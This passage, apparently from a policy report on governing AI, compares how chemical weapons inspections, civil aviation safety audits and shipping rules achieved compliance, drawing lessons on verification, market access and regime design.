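|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons and their final ingredients | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | 100 g | 100 g | 24 hours | 11 | 21 |
| Schedule 2: close precursors with some commercial use | Thiodiglycol | 1 kg to 1 tonne, by chemical | 10 kg to 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 42 | 18 |
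| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry uses in bulk | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 10 | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary products | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 137 | 8 |

Trade rules follow the same order. Members may send Schedule 1 chemicals only to other members, and the same has been true of Schedule 2 chemicals since 2000. A buyer outside the treaty must certify that it will use Schedule 3 chemicals for peaceful purposes. These rules restrict non-members' access to chemicals, and they do the most harm to countries whose factories depend on imported precursors.

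Companies report each year to an office of their own government, which passes the figures to the OPCW. According to the OPCW (2026), 66 governments had filed reports of relevant activity in 2025 by the deadline of 31 March 2026, and six more had reported none. The treaty has 193 members, so the other 121 were late or had nothing to report.

On a visit, inspectors examine the equipment, audit the plant's records and take samples. They could not catch a careful cheat from the records alone, because the reporting rules allow errors of a few per cent. At a plant that makes 1,000 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year, an error of 2% could hide 20 tonnes, enough in theory to make 26 tonnes of mustard gas, since each molecule gains weight in the reaction. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty with plutonium in bulk, but chemical inspectors can often avoid it by looking for substances that should not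 be there. Their instruments separate a sample into its components, identify each by its mass, and can detect traces of a weapon or its breakdown products in waste, or even on a wall.

A government can try to defeat this too, by scrubbing the production line before the inspectors arrive or by using the same reactors for a closely related pesticide so that the residues are ambiguous. Inspectors may then send samples to an outside laboratory for more sensitive tests.

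The larger difficulty is the number of plants. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment expected more than 25,000 worldwide to be open to inspection. Governments have declared far fewer, but even if the number is only about 5,000, the 200 industrial visits of 2024 amount to one visit per plant every 25 years. If plants were chosen at random at that rate, a company that cheated for ten years would have about a one in three chance of seeing an inspector. Plants with Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals are much more likely than average to be visited, and the rest are somewhat less likely. In its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026), Britain supported a return to 241 visits a year.

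The negotiators knew that the industrial rules were modest. The chairman described them as "not excessively ambitious" in their verification goals and meant them to build confidence over time, with a stronger instrument available for serious suspicions.

### Managed access: how a plant keeps its secrets

Companies obtained advance notice of routine visits, limits on their length, and a say in the written agreement that sets the terms for each Schedule 2 plant. They also obtained managed access, which lets a site hide what is irrelevant to compliance. Staff can cover equipment or keep a room closed, but they must offer the inspectors another way to check compliance. For instance, a company with a secret catalyst can supply samples of what goes into the reactor and what comes out, and withhold the mixture in between.

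This works because inspectors only need to know whether a plant is making or diverting chemicals for weapons. They can usually find that out without learning trade secrets, such as how the company makes a better paint. If they had to understand how the whole plant works, the company could keep much less confidential.

Chemical companies accepted inspectors looking for weapons, but they did not agree to a general safety regulator, and the industry has tried to keep the OPCW's role narrow. The International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA) has objected that some of the OPCW's work on chemical safety could imply that the industry is "fundamentally unsafe" and that the OPCW must put it right.

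Governments keep secrets as well. Eight states declared stockpiles of chemical weapons, and the OPCW still calls one of them only "a State Party" in its public reports because its government asked not to be named.

### Challenge inspections, and the vote to stop one

Routine visits go to declared plants, so they could miss a secret factory, as nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's. Challenge inspections fill this gap because they can take place anywhere on a member's territory, including military bases, and the member has no right to refuse.

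Negotiators fought over the terms until the last weeks. Some wanted to allow a few hours to prepare a site, others six days, and somebody proposed six months. One group wanted the Executive Council, the OPCW's smaller governing body, to approve each request by a two-thirds majority. Under the final rule, an inspection instead goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council's members vote within 12 hours to stop it, which they may do only if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

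The Council has 41 members. Under the two-thirds proposal, an accuser would have needed 28 votes, and a few abstentions could have defeated the request. Under the rule as adopted, the accused needs 31 votes to stop the inspection, so it proceeds if any 11 members do not vote against it.

An accused government still has some protection. If the site is undeclared, the government can keep inspectors out for up to five days after receiving notice, including up to three days of negotiation over how much they may see, and it can use managed access once they enter. It can remove documents and equipment during the delay, but removing every chemical trace would be much harder.

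No government asked for a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, and the OPCW's report for 2024 records no request that year either. The Office of Technology Assessment had predicted that requests would be rare, because asking for an inspection means accusing another government of breaking the treaty. The accuser also takes a risk, since a search that finds nothing would help a guilty government clear its name. The possibility of a search may still deter cheating, but governments have less reason to fear one after the right to request it has gone unused for decades.

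### Stockpiles, Salisbury and Syria

The OPCW's greatest success came with weapons that governments admitted to having. Eight states declared about 72,300 tonnes of chemical agents, and in July 2023 inspectors verified that the United States had destroyed the last of the declared stockpiles. Governments had also closed all 97 declared weapons factories, demolishing 74 and converting 23 to peaceful work.

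Russia and the United States took much longer to destroy their chemical weapons than they had promised. The treaty allowed ten years, with a possible extension of five, which ran out in 2012. Russia, which had warned the negotiators in 1992 that it might not meet the deadline, finished in 2017. The United States took until 2023. Other members tolerated the delay, presumably because inspectors could see that both countries were steadily destroying their weapons.

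In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons, someone poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent. A local woman died that July after handling a perfume bottle that contained the poison. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Britain asked the OPCW for technical help rather than a challenge inspection, which would have required it to name a site in Russia. The OPCW's experts confirmed which poison was used but had no mandate to say who had used it.

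The Novichok agent was not on any schedule at the time, though the general ban covered it. Members added agents of this family to Schedule 1 in 2019. A longer list would hardly have prevented the attack. In routine inspections, inspectors look for production on an industrial scale, but an assassin needs only a small amount, which a small laboratory can make.

The failure in Syria was much larger. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to destroy, but the OPCW has been asking about gaps in the declaration since 2014. Syrian forces went on using sarin and also turned to chlorine, which cities worldwide use to purify water. Chlorine is not on any of the convention's schedules, and no inspectorate could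 follow every cylinder. An international body can do little about a chemical that common until someone uses it as a weapon, and then it has to investigate the attack.

The OPCW's fact-finders could establish whether an attack had taken place, but they could not name the attacker. A joint investigation with the UN could, and it had blamed the Syrian government for several attacks before Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council in 2017. At a special session in June 2018, OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. No member has a veto there, so Russia could not block the decision. The new investigators blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, and in April 2021 members suspended Syria's vote.

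Neither step made the government disclose what it had hidden. Inspectors had a better chance of finding it only after President Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024. They visited more than 20 locations the next year, and at least two may be sites that Syria should have declared, according to Rev's transcript *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). By March 2026, war in the region had suspended further visits. That July the Executive Council adopted a decision on restoring Syria's rights, according to the Qatar Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026). Inspectors had still not established the full extent of the old programme.

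## How did civil aviation get worldwide safety rules?

Nuclear and chemical inspectors look for activities that governments have promised to avoid, whereas governments wanted civil aviation to grow. They needed common rules because an international flight takes off under one country's law and lands under another's. Many of these rules solve a coordination problem, in which each party wants to follow the common rule once the others do, so cheating brings no gain. For example, an airline gains nothing by using a different radio frequency from the airport.

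Other rules cost money to follow, especially the duty to license pilots, check aircraft and supervise airlines. A government can neglect that duty even if all its pilots use the right frequency. ICAO has written both kinds of rules since the 1940s, but it did not start checking whether governments applied them until the 1990s.

### Chicago, 1944: agreement on rules but not on routes

The United States called an aviation conference in Chicago in late 1944, when the war had left the Allies with long-range transport aircraft and thousands of trained crews. More than 950 delegates from 52 nations attended, according to the aviation chapter of Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of case studies by outside experts. Many of their governments already belonged to a treaty on air navigation signed in Paris in 1919 or one on commercial aviation signed in Havana in 1928. On 7 December,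 delegates signed the Convention on International Civil Aviation, usually called the Chicago Convention, which replaced both treaties.

Governments at the conference failed to agree on which airlines could fly where. The United States would end the war with most of the world's transport aircraft and wanted open competition. Britain, which had few, wanted an international authority to allocate routes and flights. The conference produced two side agreements for states that wanted to exchange rights in advance, but few states joined the more ambitious one, which covered the right to carry passengers. Governments instead negotiated routes in pairs, beginning with an Anglo-American treaty in 1946. According to Microsoft's chapter, the resulting system is uneven and arguably too protectionist.

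Because of this failure, a scheduled airline needs permission under the convention from each country it serves, so every government kept the power to turn a foreign airline away. Fifty years later, that power became the main way to enforce the safety rules.

Governments also had to reveal few secrets. The convention applies only to civil aircraft, not to those of air forces, and any state may ban cameras from aircraft over its territory. A provisional organisation started work in June 1945. The convention needed 26 ratifications, and the last arrived on 5 March 1947, according to ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation*. ICAO came into being thirty days later.

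The Soviet Union agreed to come to the Chicago conference but withdrew just before it opened, and joined ICAO only in 1970. ICAO therefore wrote the world's aviation rules for its first 23 years without one of the two great powers. Some Soviet allies joined earlier. Poland and Czechoslovakia are listed as parties at the end of 1965 in the copy of the treaty published by the Supreme Court of the Philippines. The Soviet airline, Aeroflot, flew to Western cities under treaties between pairs of governments, and reached New York in 1968. Members agreed on an official Russian text of the treaty in 1977, but it took effect only in 1999, according to the foreword to ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000).

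ICAO could work without the Soviet Union because Soviet absence did not make a flight from Paris to New York any less safe. Nuclear control needed Soviet participation, because the United States would not have given up its bombs under the Baruch Plan while the Soviet Union stayed outside and built its own.

### How a standard takes effect

The system rests mainly on four articles of the convention. Under Article 37, governments promise to collaborate in securing "the highest practicable degree of uniformity" in their aviation rules, but each government decides what is practicable. The article also has ICAO adopt standards on subjects including air traffic control, pilots' licences, weather reports and accident investigation.

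Article 90 sets out how ICAO adopts a standard. Technical panels research and draft it for the Air Navigation Commission, a group of 19 specialists whom governments nominate and the Council appoints. The Council, which has 36 member states, can then adopt the draft with a two-thirds majority, or 24 votes. The standard takes effect about four months later unless a majority of ICAO's 193 members, or 97 states, register their disapproval. A government that does nothing has accepted the standard, so a few reluctant or inattentive states cannot delay it for the others. ICAO also issues "recommended practices" in the same way, but states are only supposed to try to follow these.

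A government that accepts a standard in this way can still depart from it. Under Article 38, any state that finds a standard impracticable, or thinks it necessary to do something different, must notify ICAO of the difference. It has sixty days to do so after an amendment. The Council then tells every other member. The state needs nobody's consent and does not have to prove its reasons are good.

Under Article 33, a state that departs from ICAO's standards can lose other countries' recognition of its certificates. Suppose an airliner registered in Kenya lands in Paris. French officials accept the Kenyan certificates for the aircraft and its crew without testing either again, so the airline does not have to satisfy a separate regulator in every country it serves. But France must accept the certificates only if Kenya's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. If an aircraft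 fell short of a standard when its government certified it, its papers must list the defects, and Article 40 bars it from international flights unless the countries it enters agree. A state may therefore keep a lower standard for domestic flights, but its airlines risk losing their international routes.

According to Microsoft's chapter, this usually gives governments that have notified a difference a motive to bring their rules into line eventually. ICAO's technical standards have spread widely, including those for the cockpit system that warns pilots of a possible collision, the data recorders that investigators recover after a crash, and the carrying of lithium batteries by air.

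A weakness of recognition is that one regulator's mistake can spread to other countries. American officials certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and other countries accepted it, some after limited checks of their own. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. ICAO has no power to ground an aircraft, so national regulators had to do it one by one. China's regulator grounded the MAX two days before the American one did.

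ICAO's formal penalties are closing members' airspace to an airline and suspending a state's vote. They apply only after the airline or state defies a final ruling in a dispute between members. Governments rarely bring such disputes to ICAO, and its Council decides even fewer, because the route treaties between pairs of countries usually offer a quicker procedure.

### American inspectors visit foreign regulators

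Article 33 compares different countries' requirements, but it does not cover a ministry that has copied ICAO's standards into law but employs nobody to apply them. For nearly half a century, no outsider systematically looked for such cases.

In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel while waiting to land in New York and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people. Poor communication between the crew and American controllers contributed to the accident, but the crash also raised the question of who was supervising foreign airlines. In mid-1991 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, began trial visits to twelve countries whose airlines wanted to fly to the United States. Because of what it found, the FAA made the programme permanent in August 1992, according to its *International Aviation Safety Assessments (IASA) Program*.

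The FAA assesses the foreign regulator rather than the airline. When an airline applies for permission to serve the United States, FAA officials visit its home regulator and check whether its supervision meets ICAO's standards. If the regulator passes, the airline can get its permit. If it fails and its airlines already fly to the United States, the FAA freezes their services at the existing level, may inspect their aircraft more often on the ground, and discusses with the foreign government how to fix the regulator's shortcomings. If they aren't fixed within a reasonable time, the FAA can recommend that the Department of Transportation suspend or revoke the airlines' permits.

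The FAA has published its ratings since 1994. It used three categories at first and has used two since 2000. A country in Category 1 meets ICAO's standards for supervision, and a country in Category 2 does not. When the FAA moved Mexico to Category 2 in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add any, and American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican airlines' flights under their own flight numbers. The FAA gave Mexico technical help and restored it to Category 1 in September 2023.

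The European Union instead keeps a list of airlines with serious safety deficiencies and bans them from flying to or within its territory. If a country's regulator is weak enough, the list can include every airline that regulator has certified.

### ICAO starts its own audits

American assessors had exposed a gap in ICAO's work. In 1995, according to ICAO's *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits*, some other member governments complained that the organisation had no way to ensure that all states met their duty to supervise. ICAO responded with voluntary assessments, which donor governments paid for. It carried out 67 in two years and found what it called a worldwide problem. The heads of national aviation authorities met in Montreal in November 1997 and asked for mandatory audits. The Assembly, in which all members sit, agreed the following year.

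The audits began on 1 January 1999. Every government had to sign the same agreement with ICAO, without changes, so none could negotiate an easier audit. ICAO paid for the audits from its regular budget, so they did not depend on donors. The first round covered pilots' licences, the operation of aircraft and their airworthiness, because a country's standards in these areas affect other countries whenever one of its aircraft lands abroad. A later round, which ended in 2010, covered all the safety standards and involved about 40 audits a year, by ICAO's count. Over six years that is about 240 audits, enough to visit all of the roughly 190 members and return to some. Chemical inspectors have thousands of plants to cover and reach a far smaller share of them.

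The auditors examine eight elements of a state's supervision, including its laws, trained staff, licensing and handling of known dangers. The state's score for "effective implementation" is the percentage of their questions that it answers satisfactorily. The worldwide average was between 60% and 70% in the late 2010s, so governments that had accepted the standards decades earlier were still failing about a third of the questions on average. The score measures supervision rather than accidents, so a country with few flights can score badly for years without a crash.

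If the auditors find that a state cannot properly oversee its airlines, they can record a "significant safety concern". ICAO's *The Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* explains that this is a judgement on the government and does not necessarily mean any particular airline or aircraft is unsafe. By March 2023, ICAO had completed 1,000 audits and other visits under the programme.

Governments let other people see the results only by degrees:

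| Year | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1997 | Only the assessed state sees its results |
| 1999 | All members can read a summary on a secure website |
| 2004 | Members agree to share full reports with one another under the next round of audits |
| 2006 | Heads of aviation authorities agree to publish results on ICAO's public website |
| 2007 | Members agree that all of them should see unresolved significant safety concerns at once |
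| 2008 | Publishing a summary becomes compulsory on 23 March |
| 2010 | The Assembly tells the Council to find a way to make significant safety concerns public |

The first audit excerpts made public were old. AeroSafety World (2007), an industry magazine, noted that they came from audits in 1999–2001 and follow-up visits up to 2004, although some governments had since added notes on their progress. By July 2008 anyone could look up results from that round of audits for 162 states, and AeroSafety World (2008) listed final reports from the newer round for countries including Indonesia, Italy and New Zealand.

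### Did publicity or market access make governments comply?

People who want an AI body without sanctions often cite ICAO. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), the lawyer Jianyun Huang argues that ICAO's standards achieved near-universal adoption "not through sanctions but through Article 38". On this view, governments follow the standards because other governments can see who departs from them.

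This account reasonably explains how the standards got into national law, but not how governments came to apply them. Article 38 had been in force for almost fifty years when the first assessors found widespread neglect. In the FAA's first round of visits, two-thirds of foreign authorities had deficiencies. Notification depends on self-reporting by governments, and a ministry with too few inspectors may not know how far it falls short, or may choose not to report it.

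Published audits are a stronger form of transparency because an outsider collects the evidence. ICAO believes that governments fix problems faster when more people can see the results. But the audits were confidential, or nearly so, for their first years. In 2005 the trade publication FlightGlobal still called the system "benign" and questioned whether its new measures would be effective. By then, the FAA had been restricting airlines for more than a decade.

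The FAA credits its programme with a large improvement. Its policy statement in the Federal Register (2022) reports that 90% of rated countries were in Category 1 and offers this as broad evidence that the assessments work. This figure is not directly comparable with those from the early years, because since 2013 the FAA has removed countries from the list when they have no flights to the United States, no shared flights with American airlines and little contact with the FAA. At first it waited four years before removing a country, and in 2022 it cut the wait to two.

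Suppose the FAA rates 100 countries, of which 70 pass and 30 fail. If 22 of the failing countries have no American service and drop off the list, the pass rate rises from 70% to about 90% (70 of 78) without any regulator improving. Passing countries can also drop off, but failing ones are more likely to because their airlines are not allowed to start new services. Some of the progress is surely real, as Mexico's recovery suggests, but we can't tell how much from the two percentages.

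Assad Kotaite, then president of ICAO's Council, gave the aviation journalist Graham Warwick another explanation for poor supervision. He said states had the political will to follow the standards but lacked information, money or the necessary laws. Some 85 governments had asked for a voluntary audit, at a time when ICAO would not have published the result. This is good evidence that many wanted help, though the American assessments had already begun, and a government may well have wanted to find its problems privately before the FAA arrived. If Kotaite was right, neither embarrassment nor exclusion is enough by itself, because a poor country still has to find and pay qualified inspectors. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) gives his view some support, since its Category 2 list includes Bangladesh and the small authority that six eastern Caribbean states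 share.

Loss of access also works slowly on a country whose airlines can prosper without it. Indonesia fell to Category 2 in 2007, and the EU banned all its airlines that year. The FAA restored the country's rating only in 2016, and the EU lifted the last of its bans in 2018. Meanwhile, Indonesia's airlines grew quickly in a huge domestic market. The threat has even less force against a country with no airline that wants to fly to America or Europe, and the FAA does not normally assess such a country.

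The effects of publicity and market access are hard to separate because the FAA considers bad ICAO audit results, and governments' failure to act on them, when it decides which countries to reassess. A bad published audit thus gives rich countries grounds to restrict an airline, so governments have a reason to care about their audits. Judging by the timing and by cases like Mexico's, access to the American and European markets has probably done more than publicity to improve supervision where airlines depend on those markets. Elsewhere, governments have had less to fear from restrictions, and technical help has mattered more.

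Access has been much less effective for imposing rules that other governments have not accepted. Aircraft produce about 2.5% of the world's carbon emissions, and the EU grew tired of waiting for ICAO to limit them. In 2012 it began to apply its own carbon market to foreign airlines flying to and from Europe. China forbade its airlines to take part without permission, and the United States passed a law allowing its government to do the same. Within the year, the EU suspended the scheme for flights to and from other continents. ICAO's members later agreed on a weaker arrangement in which airlines offset some of their emissions. China and Russia declined to join its voluntary phase, which lasts until the end of 2026.

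## How did shipping rules come to be obeyed?

Aviation had a working international organisation within three years of the Chicago conference. Shipping is a far older industry, but governments took ten years to set up a much weaker organisation for it. A conference in Washington had rejected a permanent shipping body in 1889 because, according to the IMO's *Convention on the International Maritime Organization*, the industry distrusted any attempt to control it or restrict its commercial freedom.

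### A ten-year wait for a consultative body

A conference in Geneva adopted the convention founding the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization on 6 March 1948. It became the IMO in 1982. The convention set out the organization's safety duties in half a sentence, and they caused little trouble. Governments objected to its economic duties, which were to discourage "discrimination" in shipping and to consider complaints about "unfair restrictive practices" by shipping companies. Many governments reserved cargoes for their own ships at the time, and shipping lines openly agreed on freight rates among themselves.

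Governments were slow to ratify the convention. Some feared that the organisation would interfere with their national fleets and laws, and others suspected that the few countries that dominated shipping had written the convention for their own benefit. They hesitated even though the drafters had limited the organisation to "consultative and advisory" functions, so it could draft treaties and recommend them to governments but could not adopt them. To take effect, the convention needed ratification by 21 states, including seven with at least a million gross tons of shipping each (gross tonnage measures a ship's internal volume). It reached that threshold on 17 March 1958, when Egypt and Japan ratified it.

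Many governments attached reservations when they joined. Several warned, in identical wording, that they might withdraw if the organisation took up matters "of a purely commercial or economic nature". By its first meeting in January 1959, it was clear that the organisation would have to keep to technical subjects, mainly safety. *The Curriculum of Imco*, an early scholarly article, calls the organisation "a child of suspicion" and notes that Greece had withdrawn.

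Governments later gave the organisation more responsibility. In 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off England and spilled its oil, and members responded by adding marine pollution to the organisation's work. In 1977 they agreed to delete the words "consultative and advisory", but the change did not take effect until 1984.

### Silence as consent

Slow ratification also held up the organisation's technical work. Under the older shipping treaties, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the parties had formally accepted it, which became harder to achieve as more states joined. If a treaty comes into force with 15 parties and grows to 90, an amendment needs 60 acceptances, four times as many as the treaty needed. Governments adopted amendments to the 1960 version of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main safety treaty, six times between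 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to take effect, according to the IMO's *Conventions*.

In the early 1970s the members switched to tacit acceptance, by which an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough states object. Under the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (MARPOL), an amendment fails if a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Governments normally have at least ten months to object, and the amendment takes effect six months after the deadline. For example, the deadline for objecting to a change to the survey rules for older tankers was 1 April 2014. Nobody objected, and the change took effect on 1 October, as the University of Oregon's *Amendments To Annex I (Condition Assessment Scheme)* records.

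Tacit acceptance works because most governments that fail to ratify a technical amendment have no objection but have not got round to ratifying it. The new procedure counts their inaction as consent, whereas the old one counted it as refusal.

ICAO also treats silence as acceptance, but every state counts equally, and it takes a majority to stop a standard. The IMO's tonnage test gives extra weight to countries with large ship registers. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's tonnage, so with one or two allies they could block an amendment that every other government wanted. They have good reason not to. A state that objects is not bound by the amendment, but parties to MARPOL must not treat ships from outside the treaty more favourably than their own, so a ship cannot escape the rules by flying the flag of a country that never joined.

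The procedure applies to amendments but not to new treaties, which still need ratification. In 2009, governments meeting in Hong Kong adopted a convention on the safe scrapping of ships, but it did not come into force until 2025.

### Who checks the ship

The IMO has no power to enforce its treaties. Enforcement is mainly the duty of the flag state, the country where a ship is registered, which must inspect its ships and punish violations even on the high seas. But a Greek owner can register a ship in Liberia or Panama, and these countries earn fees from each registration. If one register becomes strict, owners can move their ships to another.

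Most flag states leave the technical work to classification societies, private organisations that set standards for building ships and survey ships throughout their working lives. The first society began in eighteenth-century London, where insurers wanted to know which ships were sound. Acting on behalf of governments, the societies now also issue many of the certificates that IMO treaties require. Owners need their approval for commercial reasons too, because insurers and customers avoid ships without it.

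The weakness of this arrangement is that the owner chooses and pays the society. A society may lose customers if it fails too many ships, although passing bad ones risks its reputation with insurers. Port inspections provide an outside check on its work. ClassNK, a large Japanese society, counted 425 detentions in 2025 among the ships it had classed, according to *Fire safety and ageing ships signal PSC compliance pressure* (2026), a summary by the marine surveyors' institute IIMS. Those ships had all passed their surveys, but they had 1,752 defects serious enough to justify detention, or about four per detention.

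These port inspections, known as port state control, are the strongest part of the system. Officials normally accept a foreign ship's certificates, but if they have "clear grounds" to believe that the ship does not match its papers, SOLAS requires them to keep it in port until it can sail without danger to the people on board. The flag state cannot prevent the inspection because the ship is already in another country's port, whereas nuclear inspectors need a government's consent to enter its territory. Detention also punishes the owner immediately, since a detained ship earns nothing.

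If only one port enforced the rules strictly, it might lose business to its neighbours. Fourteen European countries therefore agreed in 1982 to coordinate their inspections under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, and other regions have since made similar agreements. The Paris agreement now has 27 members, which share their inspection results through a common database. In 2025 they carried out 16,474 inspections, detained 688 ships and banned 19 from their ports, according to Human Rights at Sea's *Paris MoU report highlights Maritime Labour Convention non compliance*. The IAEA carried out only about 3,000 verification activities in 2024, though a port inspection is usually simpler.

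The Paris MoU (2026) reports that 4.18% of inspections led to a detention, up from 4.03% the year before, and that fire safety was the most common problem. Inspectors concentrate on ships they expect to be bad, so this rate doesn't show what share of the world's ships are unsafe. The secretariat ranks flag states as white, grey or black according to their ships' detentions over three years, and it rates classification societies in a similar way. These ratings help determine which ships the members inspect. An owner who picks a lax register can therefore expect more inspections, which offsets some of the savings.

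Port inspectors can do little about a ship that trades only between lax ports. They also see a ship only when it is in port, and may find no trace of what the crew did at sea.

The IMO itself checks governments. Since 1997 it has had the authority to judge whether countries train and certify seafarers properly. Its general audits, mandatory since 2016, cover a state's duties towards its own ships, foreign ships in its ports, and its coastal waters. They run on a seven-year cycle, so auditors must visit about 25 of the 176 members a year. The United States restricts a country's airlines after a bad assessment by the FAA, but no large market closes its ports to a country's ships after a bad IMO audit, so shipowners have more to fear from port inspectors.

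### Two rules for the same oil

In the 1970s governments tried two ways of stopping oil tankers from polluting the sea, and the political scientist Ronald Mitchell compared the results. After delivering its cargo, a tanker used to wash out some of its empty tanks and fill others with seawater to keep the ship stable. The water mixed with oil left on the tank walls, and the crew pumped the mixture into the sea before reaching port. In *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, Mitchell (1995) puts the leftover oil at about 0.4% of the cargo, or 400 tons for an average tanker. Tankers were discharging a million tons or more a year this way, twice as much as accidents released.

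One set of rules in MARPOL limits how much oil a tanker may discharge. Within 50 miles of the coast, the discharge must leave no visible oil. Farther out, the tanker may release up to 60 litres per mile. That limit alone would let it discharge all 400 tons of oil over a voyage of roughly 7,700 miles, so MARPOL also limits the total for each voyage to 1/15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity, which is less than 7 tons for a tanker that carries 100,000 tons. If every captain obeyed, hardly any oil from tank cleaning would reach the sea.

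The other set of rules requires equipment. Segregated ballast tanks hold only seawater, so the ballast never touches oil. Crude oil washing systems clean the cargo tanks with oil from the cargo instead of water. Large tankers built before 1980 needed one of the two systems, those built from 1980 to 1982 needed segregated tanks, and later ones needed both.

| | Discharge limits | Required equipment |
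|---|---|---|
| Cost | Careful operation could save $17,000 of oil per voyage | Segregated tanks cost $5 million per ship and $1,500 per voyage |
| Industry's position | Mostly in favour | Most shipping states objected |
| How officials detect a violation | Air and sea patrols; suspiciously clean tanks at the loading port | Inspection during construction or in any port |
| Who can act | Near the coast, the state that detects it; for the limit per mile, only the flag state's courts | Any port state, which can prosecute or detain the ship |
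| Result | Tankers widely broke the limits | Owners almost universally installed the equipment |

Mitchell (1994), in *Regime design matters*, found "dramatically higher levels of compliance" with the equipment rule than with the discharge limits, even though cost and industry support both favored the limits. The comparison is a good natural experiment because both rules applied to the same countries over the same period, and shipowners had strong economic reasons to break either. Differences between countries or changes in public opinion therefore cannot easily explain the result.

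The $17,000 saving gave independent shipowners little reason to obey the discharge limits, because the oil belonged to the company whose cargo the tanker carried. Mitchell notes that oil companies liked the limit for the whole voyage because it forced independent owners to stop throwing oil away.

Compliance differed mainly because of how easy it was to cheat and how likely cheating was to be caught. A captain could break the discharge limits on every voyage, at night and far from land. A patrol that found an oil slick still had to prove which ship had left it, and often had to rely on the flag state to prosecute. Inspectors at loading ports could have caught a tanker that arrived with clean tanks, but oil-exporting countries had little reason to delay the ships that carried their exports.

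An owner who wanted to evade the equipment rule had to do so when ordering the ship. The owner would have needed a shipyard to build an illegal tanker, a classification society to certify it and an insurer to cover it. For years afterwards, any port inspector could have detained the ship. In a second article, Mitchell (1994) concludes that the successful rules worked by "preventing most violations" and relied much less on catching violators afterwards.

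Mitchell's comparison measures compliance, not how clean the water is. Segregated tanks ensure that complying also prevents pollution, since ballast that has never touched oil is harmless to pump out. Other equipment is easier to bypass. Ships must also carry separators that remove oil from engine-room waste water, and some crews have fitted what sailors call a "magic pipe" to get around them. In 2016 Princess Cruises agreed to pay $40 million over such a case, involving a ship that had the required separator on board.

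The choice of what to regulate can remove the need for an intrusive inspectorate. To enforce the discharge limits fully, governments would have needed observers on tankers or constant surveillance of the oceans. The equipment rule needed only officials who were already in port, and they did not have to see the company's books or trust the captain. This approach works if the regulated object is visible, lasts a long time, and makes the harmful act difficult or pointless. Whether it could work for AI depends on whether chips or data centres meet those conditions. It can also be expensive. Shipowners spent $5 million per tanker on segregated tanks to prevent pollution that, in theory, careful crews could have prevented at a profit.

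The equipment rule also had the backing of the United States, which had taken over leadership on the issue from Britain and was both more powerful and much more committed (Mitchell 1993, *Intentional Oil Pollution*). The Americans wanted double hulls, which cost even more, and other governments accepted segregated tanks largely to avoid them.

### The Net-Zero Framework

The United States has recently used its power to oppose a new shipping rule. In April 2025 an IMO committee approved the Net-Zero Framework, a plan to cut greenhouse gas emissions from ships, as an amendment to MARPOL. It would apply to ships of more than 5,000 gross tons, which emit 85% of the carbon dioxide from international shipping, according to the IMO (2025). Their fuel would have to produce steadily lower emissions per unit of energy. Ships that missed their targets would pay into a fund to reward cleaner fuels and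 help developing countries.

Sixty-three countries voted for the plan and 16, mostly oil producers, voted against it. The American delegation had walked out midway, calling efforts to put a price on carbon "blatantly unfair", Carbon Brief reported in *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero* (2025). Support was also weaker than it appears from these totals. *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by the international shipowners' association BIMCO, notes that many states with strong views abstained.

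The committee met again in October 2025 to adopt the framework. *IMO Delays Vote on Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year* (Schuler, 2025) reports that the Trump administration threatened supporters, especially developing countries, with tariffs and sanctions before and during the meeting. The United States also proposed dropping tacit acceptance for this amendment, so that it would take effect only after two-thirds of the parties had accepted it in writing. Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules* quotes the American argument that this was a "simple way to forestall" concerns about cost. Supporters replied that such a slow procedure would make the framework's fixed dates meaningless.

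The committee never voted on the American proposal. On 17 October Saudi Arabia called for a vote to adjourn for a year, and the motion passed by 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions. It would have failed if four of the 57 had voted against it. China and Russia voted for the delay, the EU countries and Brazil voted against, and Greece and Japan abstained. Argus' *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025) reports that some countries that had supported the framework in April voted to adjourn.

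American officials claimed the result as a victory. The margin was so narrow that their threats may well have decided the vote, but there were other reasons for the delay. Several governments doubted that a pollution treaty should raise money, and Singapore wanted more time for talks. The Maritime Executive's *IMO fails to adopt and adjourns for one year the Net-Zero Framework* reports that supporters also feared a narrow victory, because states with more than half of the world's tonnage could still have blocked the framework by objecting afterwards. Tacit acceptance stops delay and inattention from holding up a rule, but it does not stop organised opposition from countries with large fleets.

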